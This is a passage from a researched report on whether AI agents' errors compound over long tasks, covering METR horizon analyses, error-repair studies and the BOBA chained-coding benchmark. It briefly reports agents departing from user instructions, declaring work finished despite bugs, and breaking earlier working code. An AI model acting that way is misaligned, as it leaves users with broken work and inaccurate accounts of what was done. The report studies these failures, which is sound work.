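Zhao repeated the analysis with different selections of tasks and runs, which produced more than 600 intervals. None lay entirely above 1, so these analyses give no evidence of falling risk. They don't rule it out either, because many intervals include values above and below 1.

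The results are more definite for the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table shows how many had an interval entirely below 1, which indicates rising risk.

| Runs and tasks included | Older data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Only pairs of runs from separate batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks timed on real people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

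Pairs from separate batches are the safest evidence, because a fault shared within a batch would inflate k. Only five of the strongest models in the newer data had enough such pairs, and three of them clearly showed rising risk. For the other two, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, the intervals for 1/k extended above 1, to 1.19 and 1.05.

Zhao's estimates from the newer data put 1/k at 0.52 for o3 and 0.53 for the later Opus 4.6, so k was about 1.9 for both. By the same estimates, the 50% horizon grew from 188 minutes to 664. This is consistent with the curve having only moved, but each model's k could be anywhere between about 1.1 and 3.4, so the estimates could miss a considerable change in shape.

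### A long task is not a short one continued

These estimates describe risk within a task only if the start of a long task carries the same risks as a complete shorter task. For example, the first two hours of a four-hour task would have to carry the same risks as an entire two-hour task. Zhao couldn't test this assumption because METR's data never include the same task at two lengths.

METR's way of choosing tasks gives some reason to doubt it. METR wants tasks that don't trivially split into independent pieces, so it would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. The first hour of such a job may have little in common with a one-hour task.

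Without the assumption, a k above 1 means only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. A four-hour task could then be more than twice as risky as a two-hour task because it is harder from the start. Zhao considers both explanations possible, and telling them apart requires experiments that vary the length of the same task.

The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, that any link between a task's difficulty and METR's decision to rerun it is the same at every length, and that separate runs are independent. A leftover correlation between runs of 0.57 to 0.77 would be enough to explain the apparent rise in risk for the strongest models in the older data, and 0.26 would be enough for one model in the newer data.

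Zhao's estimates also assume that METR's formula correctly describes the single-run curve. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch casts doubt on that assumption, but this probably matters little for the strongest models, whose horizons are far beyond 30 minutes. When Zhao left out all tasks shorter than eight minutes, the results hardly changed.

The result for tasks timed on real people is more troubling. Using fewer tasks widens every interval, which explains part of the change from nine models to none, but the estimates also moved. In the newer data, the median 1/k was 0.78 for timed tasks, 0.98 for tasks with estimated times, and 0.66 when Zhao combined them. The groups of models differ slightly, but it is odd that the combined figure is lower than both of the others.

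One possible cause is the mix of tasks. Estimated human times are much more common among METR's long tasks than its short ones. If the two kinds of task have different curves, combining them can make k look higher than it is for either kind. Zhao mentions this and errors in the human times as possible explanations, but hasn't established the cause. So the case for rising risk rests mainly on the older data, and even there Zhao calculated each model's interval separately, without correcting for the number of intervals.

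### What a stable shape says about limits

If recent models had overcome an obstacle found mainly in long tasks, their success on those tasks should have improved more than the curve's usual movement predicts, changing its shape. METR's data don't clearly show this extra improvement, which counts against that kind of breakthrough, though noise could be hiding a small improvement.

But the curve could also keep its shape if models were overcoming limits. For example, models might never fail by chance. Each task might contain one obstacle that a model either can or can't get past, and longer tasks might tend to have harder obstacles. If each new model got past harder obstacles at every task length, its curve could move to the right without changing shape, even though every improvement came from overcoming a limit.

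Repeated runs would identify this imaginary agent, because it would get the same result each time and its 1/k would be zero. For the strongest real models, Zhao's estimates of 1/k using all pairs of runs range from 0.24 to 0.74, between an agent whose results never vary and one whose risk is constant within each task. The curve could therefore have moved partly because models overcame obstacles and partly because they made fewer random mistakes.

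The formulas may also hide the clearest sign of a limit, the ceiling on success that a missing skill creates. The Weibull and log-logistic curves both start at 100%, so neither can show a ceiling. If some tasks of every length required a skill the model lacked, the fitted curve would be flatter instead. If a newer model acquired the skill, the curve would become steeper, and an analyst might attribute the change to noise.

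METR's Barry tried more flexible curves that don't start at 100%, but METR has too few tasks to determine their shape. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, including the flexible curves, and its 80% horizon varied by a factor of 2.

These comparisons also stop before the releases that people praised most in the second half of 2026. The newest model in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis is Claude Mythos, which METR added in May, and Zhao's newest models are from February. Neither analysis can show whether the curve changed shape with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

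## Within one long run, do errors compound or get corrected?

METR's data compare different tasks, so they can't show what happens after an agent makes a mistake partway through a job. Long jobs will usually fail if mistakes stay and cause others, but they need not be much riskier than short ones if the agent finds and repairs its mistakes. Records of individual runs, and experiments that lengthen the same task, give more direct evidence.

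### The argument that long outputs must fail

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models are "doomed" because they write one token at a time, and each token has some chance e of taking the answer outside the correct set. If the model can't return to that set, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n, which is the p^n rule with tokens in place of steps. According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, LeCun called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in slides from September 2025.

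Under the formula, if each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 10,000-token program is right about once in 22,000 attempts. Coding agents often write more than 10,000 tokens in a successful run, so either their error rate is far below 0.1% or the formula doesn't describe them.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists the formula's three assumptions: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never repairs one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He added that training could cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the long tail of other requests was too large to cover.

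*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes the first two assumptions. It argues that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the others become easier to predict as the text goes on. The risk of error would then depend on the number of important decisions. A 10,000-token program with 20 such decisions, each 99% reliable, would be right 82% of the time. But the paper bases this account on other people's results and does not measure its error rates together on any one benchmark.

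Errors that cluster also ruin fewer runs than the same number of errors spread evenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls the independence of errors a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. It describes evidence that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

The assumption that errors are never repaired matters most for coding agents. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that software around the model could check for an error, go back and try something else. This software, called a harness, makes this possible whenever it lets the agent run tests and read the results.

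### What repair does to the arithmetic

Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states. Suppose that a job in good order goes wrong with probability q at each step, and that a job that has gone wrong is put right with probability r at each step. The chance that it is in good order after n steps is

r / (q + r) + [q / (q + r)] × (1 − q − r)^n

If r is zero, this is LeCun's formula. If q is 1% and r is 10%, the chance of success falls to 91% within about 50 steps and stays there, even after 10,000 steps. A modest ability to repair errors would therefore remove the limit, provided that every error stays repairable.

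Some errors never get corrected. An agent may delete a file that has no copy, or declare the job finished without noticing a bug. If the agent repairs a share f of its errors and any unrepaired error ruins the job, its chance of success over n steps is (1 − q(1 − f))^n, where q is the chance of an error at each step. The table shows this chance for q = 1%.

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
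|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Success still falls exponentially, only more slowly. So LeCun can be right that errors compound while his critics are right that agents recover.

### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

The formula could also overestimate success if each error makes the next one more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with their running-total task, which needs no planning or outside knowledge. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of them, and got worse only when they had to keep a running total.

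Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. An earlier error therefore didn't make later turns count as wrong, yet accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on. To find out why, they rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

With an error-free history, the largest models Sinha and colleagues tested, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Smaller models had got worse by then, so length alone can lower accuracy. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text as it began, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more of them.

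Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason this way were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when the history had no errors. Reasoning also let models do many more additions in a single reply. The table shows how many they could do with at least 80% accuracy, and the error rate per addition this implies if errors are independent.

| Model | Additions in one reply | Implied error rate per addition |
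|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no reasoning | 6 at most | 3.7% or more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 | about 0.2% or less |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.05% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |

GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 could mean only that it makes a fifth as many errors. The difference between DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, R1, looks more like a removed limit. In a harder version of the task, even the biggest models couldn't multiply two small matrices without reasoning, but with reasoning they could multiply longer chains. LeCun pointed out in the podcast that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token. A model that writes out its working can therefore do more computation before it answers.

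However, the reasoning models did not repair their errors, so a total that was wrong at turn 10 would still be wrong at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, which may be why errors in those answers did not cause new ones. The experiment shows that mistakes need not spread, but it gives little evidence about whether models can find and undo them.

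Later studies found similar effects in other models. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer in the conversation and asked the same question again, without saying that the answer was wrong. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported that performance dropped by 38% on spatial reasoning problems and 40% on programming. Gemini had a small reasoning budget, so reasoning may not always protect a model. This test differs from keeping a running total, because here a model fails just by repeating the wrong answer.

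*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested whether small coding models do better when they are shown their own failed program or when they start again. Seeing the failed program made the 1.5-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models do worse, but the difference disappeared at 7 billion parameters. Showing the models correct solutions to other problems did no harm, so the extra text was not the cause.

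### Does success fall faster than independent errors predict?

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal et al.) found that models succeeded less often on long tasks than on short ones. The study covered 23,392 runs by ten open models on coding, web research and document tasks. The models completed 76% of tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 60% of tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, about 50% of tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% of longer ones.

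Most of these numbers don't support the conclusion. Khanal and colleagues treat the 30-minute-to-two-hour tasks as about four times as long as the shortest, so with a constant error rate, a model with success rate p on the shortest tasks should score p^4 on the longer ones. The models' average of 76% on the shortest tasks gives a prediction of 34%, well below the actual 50%. Calculating p^4 for each model before averaging is fairer, and gives 46%. Eight of the ten models beat their predicted rate. GLM-4.5 Air fell slightly short, with 79% against 81%, and only Qwen3 30B fell well short, with 22% against 33%.

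The step from short to medium tasks fits the claim better. If medium tasks are twice as long as short ones, six of the ten models did worse on them than p^2 predicts, one of them by only a fraction of a percentage point. After that, average success fell more slowly and then stopped falling. If errors had built up at a constant or rising rate, it would have kept falling.

The factor of four is also an assumption. The third group of tasks takes a person at least six times as long as the first, but the difference in the number of agent actions can be much smaller, because some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more need only four to eight actions. A partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest coding tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks.

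Khanal and colleagues also found that more runs failed near the start when tasks were long. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They take this as evidence that errors persist and cause more errors. But these runs ended before errors had much time to build up, so it seems at least as likely that the long tasks were harder from the start.

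*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) avoids this problem by varying the length of the same task. The agent follows a hidden chain, inspecting each link to reveal the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four links, but its success rate was 87% with eight and 13% with 16. Had its error rate per link stayed constant, the eight-link result would imply 76% with 16. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% with eight links to 27% with 16, compared with the 45% that a constant error rate would give. These agents did get worse as the run went on, though both models date from 2024.

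Mittal also pooled his longer runs and found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. Some of that fall may come from early errors that the agent never repaired, because one wrong balance can make every later balance wrong too. His projections for real work are less convincing, because he gives a success rate of 42% for eight-step tasks, but his formula and his average reliability of 0.61 per step give only 2%.

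The newest models still do worse on longer tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides command-line tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed a typical segment 88% of the time, and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Multiplied over six segments, those rates give 47% and 16%, so a modest gap grows with task length. But these figures can't show whether errors are independent, because each segment's rate counts only the runs that reached that segment. Multiplying such rates gives the share of runs that passed all six, whatever the pattern of errors.

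*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code that simulates chains of events in 3D scenes. Claude Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five steps, but fell more gradually when the model worked in the Claude Code harness. GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short chains, and it also fell less in a harness, OpenAI's Codex. The models may have improved because they could run their code and fix it, but harnesses change other things as well.

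### Which errors do agents repair?

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the mistake that caused the failure. The mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, some message or observation contradicted it before the end, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, and none of the responses removed the error.

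Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so this is weaker evidence against recovery than it sounds. An agent that repairs 99 of every 100 mistakes would appear in such a sample only when it missed one. The errors also start early partly because the annotators looked for the earliest mistake that led to the failure. Most of the runs were short too. The largest group had a median of about nine steps, so 18% of the way through is the second step. A single Claude instance annotated each run.

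In a separate check that didn't depend on the annotation, Wang and colleagues found that 26 of 58 failed runs in one group ended because a content filter stopped the main agent. The harness then submitted an answer that no agent had written. Counting those failures as the models' own mistakes would overestimate how badly errors accumulate.

Studies that include successful runs find that agents repair many more of their errors. *LH-Bench* (2026) examined 96 runs in which agents turned website designs into code. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 71% of its errors, GPT-5.2 repaired 74% and Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired 64%, each running in its own company's harness. When a compiler or similar tool reported exactly what was wrong, the agents repaired more than 85% of errors. When the only sign was an ambiguous message about configuration, they repaired 17%.

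Some unrepaired errors did not ruin the job. Gemini had the lowest repair rate and left about two errors per run unrepaired, but it deployed its site in all 30 runs. Most of the recorded errors were failed tool calls, such as a missing file or a timeout, which an agent can often work around. The table above assumes that every unrepaired error ruins the job, so the 70% overall repair rate can't be used there directly.

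When agents recover from an error, they usually do so quickly. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), the typical recovery took two steps for every model tested, although some errors, especially in web tasks, took much longer. Agents can also get stuck. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that about 30% of coding agents' runs at Meta involved misbehaviour such as repeating the same actions or departing from the user's instructions. They built a separate system to get such agents back on course, so the harness does some of the repair instead of the model.

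Sinha and colleagues found that removing old turns from the history stopped mistakes from spreading. But when a mistake remains in the work itself, hiding it from the history can make it harder to repair. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured how many of the next few values, usually including the wrong one, ended up correct.

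A note that identified the error and gave the right value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for a note that contained no information. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the right value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The right value appeared in both versions, but only the note showed that something still needed fixing. The agents had just 24 steps and often used them all, so they might have repaired more with more steps.

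### Have newer models learned to recover?

A direct test would give older and newer models the same planted errors and count how many each repairs. None of these studies does exactly that. LH-Bench compares three models of about the same age, and *When to Intervene?* found that models differ in how often they recover but doesn't show that newer ones recover more often.

There is better evidence that training can change how models respond to mistakes. A model trained only on text it didn't write gets little practice continuing from its own errors. Reinforcement learning makes it continue from its own output and rewards the final result, so noticing a mistake can increase its reward. Sinha and colleagues found that asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning. They suggest reinforcement learning as one possible reason the Qwen3 reasoning models did not show it.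 Another possible reason is that those models' earlier reasoning was removed from the history.

Nam and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning did not protect small models from errors in the conversation. Adding made-up mistakes to the training conversations improved performance on conversations with errors by 43% to 60% compared with ordinary training. This suggests that models can learn to recover from errors if they practise, and that rewarding correct answers alone may not be enough. But the experiment used short questions and models of up to about 4 billion parameters, and it doesn't show how much of the recent progress in coding agents came from such training.

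Even recent models often rely on a false record. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues paused an agent after it had changed a database and secretly undid the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed 28% of tasks when the history still recorded the change as successful, and 45% when it recorded the change as failed. An agent that always checked the database would have done equally well in both cases.

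The ability to reason without copying earlier mistakes is the best candidate for a fundamental change, at least on simple tasks. Current agents can also repair many errors, but the evidence doesn't show whether they repair a larger share than agents did two years ago. Longer successful runs could come mostly from agents making fewer errors in the first place.

Better repair of obvious errors would also help less and less. Suppose that an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and that nine in ten errors produce a clear message. It repairs 85% of the errors with a clear message and 17% of the rest. If every unrepaired error ruins the job, the agent completes 80% of 100-step jobs and 11% of 1,000-step jobs. If it instead repaired 99% of the errors with a clear message, it would complete 91% of the shorter jobs and 40% of the longer ones. About nine in ten of the remaining errors would then have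 no clear message, so the agent could improve much further only by making fewer of those errors or by finding them itself.

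## What happens when an agent builds on its own unchecked work?

If an agent doesn't fix a mistake during a run, the mistake stays in the project when the next job starts. An agent left alone for a day may do many jobs in a row this way. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models in this situation. Three were successive versions of Claude Opus, so the results also show how performance on the same work changed between versions.

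### Twenty requests in a row

The benchmark, BOBA-Bench, follows the real histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Cuadron and Gupta, who work at Amazon, picked out changes that came with new tests and grouped them into 280 chains of 20 consecutive changes. A language model wrote a request for each change using the developers' new tests, without seeing their code. For a typical request, the developers had changed about 70 lines in three files.

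The agent gets one request at a time. It edits the code, runs any tests it chooses and submits its work. Hidden tests then check the new behaviour and everything that earlier requests established, but the agent never learns the result. The next request arrives in a fresh conversation, with the code as the agent left it. Each model attempted each chain of requests eight times.

An agent can fail a request through a silent miss, where it submits work that fails the request's own hidden tests, or through a regression, where it breaks something that worked before. When a chain of requests first went wrong, regressions occurred in 44% of cases, and most broke code the same agent had written for an earlier request.

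In one example, GPT-5.6 worked on cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was for three decorators, which are labels that a programmer puts above a function, and GPT-5.6 wrote them correctly. Request 9 was for a way to stack them on one function. Working in a new conversation, GPT-5.6 concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve because the decorators had only just been added, and it redesigned them. Its own tests passed, but two of the decorators no longer worked when used alone, and they stayed broken for the rest of the chain.

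### How 95%, 74% and 51% fit together

The headline figures look inconsistent until one sees what each of them counts as a success.

| What is counted | Average of ten models | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests on correct code | about 95% | The new request's tests pass |
| Requests within chains | 74% (66% to 84%) | The new tests pass and no earlier request's tests are still failing |
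| Chains, judged at the end | 51% | All hidden tests pass after request 20 |
| Chains, judged throughout | 39% | Nothing fails at any point |

The second figure is lower than the first mainly because it counts old mistakes again. If an agent gets request 5 wrong and never repairs it, requests 6 to 20 all count as incomplete, even if the agent does each one perfectly. Of the 55,545 requests in the models' first attempts, 18% counted as incomplete only because of an earlier failure, and 8.6% added a new failure.

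The fourth figure follows from the p^n rule. In chains where nothing has gone wrong yet, the models fail 3% to 6% of requests, depending on the model. A 3% failure rate would leave 54% of 20-request chains without an error, and a 6% rate would leave 29%. When Cuadron and Gupta calculated this from each model's own rate, their predictions were at most three percentage points too high. More chains are correct at request 20 than are correct throughout, because agents sometimes repair earlier mistakes.

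The failure rate is roughly level along the chain. Every model's rate was at least as high in the last five requests as in the first five, and GPT-6 Astra's doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. If the risk within each chain stayed constant, the measured rate should fall, because difficult chains fail early and drop out of the calculation. The risk within a typical chain therefore probably rises, as Zhao tentatively found within METR's tasks. Later requests may be harder, or there may be more earlier work to break.

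Chains differ a lot in difficulty. All ten models completed 46 of the 280 chains on the first attempt, and none completed another 44. If the models had failed independently, each number would have been below one. When two models both went wrong in a chain, they first went wrong at the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. So most failures again occur on the same hard requests.

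### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 within four months in 2026.

| | Opus 4.8 (May) | Opus 5 (July) | Opus 5.5 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains correct at the end | 39.2% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| Chains with no failure at any point | 27.5% | 50.5% | 55.8% |
| Chains correct in at least one of eight attempts | 60.0% | 82.9% | 83.9% |
| Requests failed when no earlier failure remains | 9.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
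| Newly failing tests repaired during the next request | 22.4% | 25.6% | 30.1% |

(The failure rates in the fourth row are higher than the 3% to 6% above, probably because they include chains that had already gone wrong and been repaired, which tend to be harder.)

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the failure rate fell by almost two-thirds, while unprompted repair improved much less. By the end of their chains, the three models had repaired 29%, 14% and 33% of the tests that had failed at some point, so repair over a whole chain did not rise steadily.

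The difference between the first two rows is the share of chains that went wrong but ended up correct. It changed little between models, at 11.7 percentage points for Opus 4.8, 11.1 for Opus 5 and 10.9 for Opus 5.5, so almost all of the rise in completed chains matches a rise in chains where nothing failed.

This slightly understates the contribution of repair, because Opus 5.5 had fewer broken chains to rescue. On first attempts, it rescued 29% of them, compared with 16% for Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had rescued 29% of its own broken chains, it would have completed about 48% of all chains instead of 38%. If it had instead broken as few chains as Opus 5.5 but still rescued only 16% of those, it would have completed about 61%. Breaking fewer chains therefore contributed more than twice as much as rescuing a larger share of them. Opus 5.5's higher rescue rate may also come partly from having fewer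 mistakes to repair in each broken chain.

An existing mistake also raises the newer models' failure rates by about the same factor as the older model's. When one earlier request was still failing, Opus 4.8 failed at 1.7 times its usual rate, compared with 1.9 times for Opus 5 and 1.8 times for Opus 5.5.

The kinds of error provide another test, because removing a limit should mainly reduce one kind. Each Opus model received about 5,600 requests in the first attempts, and Cuadron and Gupta had a model label every failed request by kind of error. The numbers below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

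| Kind of failure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke existing behaviour | 155 | 96 | 73 |
| Left out part of the request | 148 | 37 | 21 |
| Wrong logic | 64 | 40 | 21 |
| Correct code that the program never reaches | 78 | 16 | 9 |
| Suspected fault in the test or request | 169 | 109 | 94 |
| All failures, including other kinds | 706 | 310 | 235 |

Every kind of failure became rarer, but some declined much more than others. Opus 5.5 left out part of a request about a seventh as often as Opus 4.8, and broke existing behaviour about half as often. The labels are rough, since two models labelling an earlier sample agreed only 55% of the time, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

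Opus 5.5 has nearly stopped making one kind of mistake. But Opus 4.8 made that mistake in fewer than 3% of requests, so it was almost certainly already able to follow a whole request. Failures became much less frequent, and the drop was concentrated in certain kinds of error.

There may still be individual requests that only the newer models can do. On request 9 of the cleo chain, Opus 4.8 broke the same two tests in all eight attempts, and Opus 5.5 broke them in none. Overcoming a limit would look like this, although Cuadron and Gupta chose the example for its clarity, not at random. Opus 5 also completed 64 more chains than Opus 4.8 in at least one of eight attempts. Some of these chains may have contained a request that Opus 4.8 could never do, while others may only have been unlikely to succeed. Opus 5.5 completed only three more chains than Opus 5 by the same measure, while its success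 rate per attempt was five percentage points higher, so that improvement looks almost entirely like failing less often.

Together, these figures suggest that the newer models are failing less often rather than overcoming a fundamental limit. The improvement is still very useful. If the failure rate per request stayed constant, half of Opus 4.8's chains would go wrong within about 11 requests, and half of Opus 5.5's within about 25. But for 90% of 20-request chains to contain no errors, the failure rate would have to be about 0.5% per request, and Opus 5.5's rate in chains without an earlier failure is about 2.8%.

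### What a hidden mistake does to the next request

Agents might do worse in chains of requests because their own code is hard to build on, even when it is correct. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave each agent the same request on two versions of a project. One was written by the developers and the other by the agent, which had retried each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests. Across 11 models, the success rate was on average only one percentage point lower on the agent's code, and the largest gap was 3.6 points. However, every model failed to produce a version that passed for at least 40 of the 140 projects, so the comparison leaves out many of the harder ones.

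After a silent miss, five models failed the next request's own tests 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 4% to 17% after a request they had got right. But hard requests often come one after another, so this comparison exaggerates the harm. For three models, Cuadron and Gupta also had the agent attempt the same next request starting from the developers' correct code.

| Model | Failure rate on the developers' code | Failure rate after a silent miss |
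|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The harm remains after accounting for harder requests, although the difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance. Harder requests explain about half of the original gap for Fable 5, less than half for GPT-6 Astra, and none for Kimi K3.

In these continued chains, the odds of failing the next request were 1.7 to 2.3 times as high with each additional unrepaired failure. This doesn't prove that each failure caused the next, because harder chains also have more failures.

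### Why agents miss their own mistakes

Agents nearly always test their work before submitting it, but they test it against their own understanding of the request. In the first attempts, they ran tests before 97% of submissions. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

Having another model review the work did not help much either. Cuadron and Gupta took 1,090 wrong solutions and paired each with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Ten models judged the solutions separately, without being told which model wrote them, and could write and run tests. Their judgments were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted at least 77% of the wrong solutions, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

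This is a hard test, because every wrong solution had already passed its author's checks, so most obvious bugs were gone. Some of the requests were also ambiguous, and a reviewer can't know which reading the hidden tests will accept. Even so, newer Claude models did better. Opus 4.8 rejected the wrong solution and accepted the correct one in 4.8% of pairs, Opus 5 in 9.7% and Opus 5.5 in 18.8%. Opus 5.5 still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong solutions, but these models do seem able to spot some errors.

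Telling the agent when its work has failed helps more. In another experiment, whenever a request left hidden tests failing, the agent learned that verification had failed, but not why, and got one chance to repair the work before the next request. The average share of chains correct at the end rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and three of the ten gains were small enough to be chance. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points.

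The gap between generations was also wider after the message. Opus 4.8 then repaired 36% of newly failing tests, Opus 5 repaired 43% and Opus 5.5 repaired 60%. Without the message, they repaired 22%, 26% and 30%. Newer models are much better at fixing a mistake once they know that one exists, but only slightly better at finding and fixing it unprompted.

More specific messages work better still. In a follow-up test, Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its failed requests in one round when the message named the failing tests, compared with 17% when it did not. Four rounds without the test names repaired only 29%. A person who tries a new feature and describes what went wrong could presumably supply some of this information without writing any tests.

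A supervisor's false alarms do little damage if they are rare. Cuadron and Gupta also had GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra work through chains while a supervisor rejected some of their correct submissions. Rejecting one in ten reduced completion by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half cancelled most of the benefit of having a supervisor.

### Small projects, faulty tests and lost memory

All the projects are in Python, and half had no more than 424 lines of code when their first chain began. Large company codebases have more existing behaviour that an agent could break, but they often have better tests too.

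Language models wrote the requests and checked that they were complete, and no human has yet reviewed them. After the main runs, one model re-examined the suspicious failures and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests, about one in six, to faulty hidden tests. The agents' true failure rates may therefore be somewhat lower than reported. Cuadron and Gupta had also removed 14 chains after seeing results, because the hidden tests for those chains assumed that the agent would write earlier code the way the developers did.

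Some models may have seen these projects in training. Opus 5.5 reproduced the rest of a code change from the benchmark almost word for word 19% of the time when given the first part, and Opus 4.8 did so 5% of the time. But neither model did measurably better on the projects it had memorised, so memorisation probably explains little of the gap between them.

The main results also come from one simple harness, mini-swe-agent. Four models were also tested on 58 of the chains with three other harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex, and none completed more chains than with mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3-Flash completed far fewer, so the harness matters for some models.

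Starting a fresh conversation for each request may matter more than any of this. In earlier runs, Cuadron and Gupta kept a single conversation throughout each chain, and Fable 5 got every request right in 66% of chains. With fresh conversations, its first attempts were free of failures in only 36%. The figure fell from 52% to 36% for GPT-6 Astra and from 48% to 33% for Kimi K3. The two kinds of run differ in other ways, so they are not strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that agents make some of these mistakes because they can't remember what they did, as GPT-5.6 did with the decorators. A harness that preserved more of that memory might prevent them without changing the model.

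### Untidy code or broken behaviour?

An agent's code can also get worse without failing any test. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. At each stage, the agent extends its own earlier program to meet a new specification. The specification describes only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the internal design.

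Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that is in overly complicated functions, defined as those with more than ten independent paths through them. A function's complexity here is its number of independent paths times the square root of its length.

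Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. The agents' code was about twice as eroded and more than twice as verbose as the code in 473 human-written open-source projects, and erosion rose in only 53% of those projects. The human projects involved different work, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

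No model completed all the stages of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test, old and new, at 14.8% of stages and all the new tests at 28.1%. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 showed no clear progress, passing every test at 9.2%, 9.7% and 8.2% of stages, although METR's 50% horizon more than doubled from 4.5 to 4.6. Opus did improve on tests of the main features alone, passing them at 58% of stages with 4.5 and 67% with 4.6. It seems to have got better at each stage's main features without becoming more reliable at handling errors and unusual cases or keeping earlier features working.

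The untidy code may not have caused the failures. Later stages may simply be harder, and Orlanski and colleagues did not test the same stage on clean code to rule this out. In their experiment with prompts, asking GPT-5.5 to avoid sloppy code cut erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Two other models also wrote tidier code without passing more stages.

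*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. Agents attempted each of the later changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from their own. The study covered nearly 2,000 such pairs of attempts, using two models, each in five different systems.

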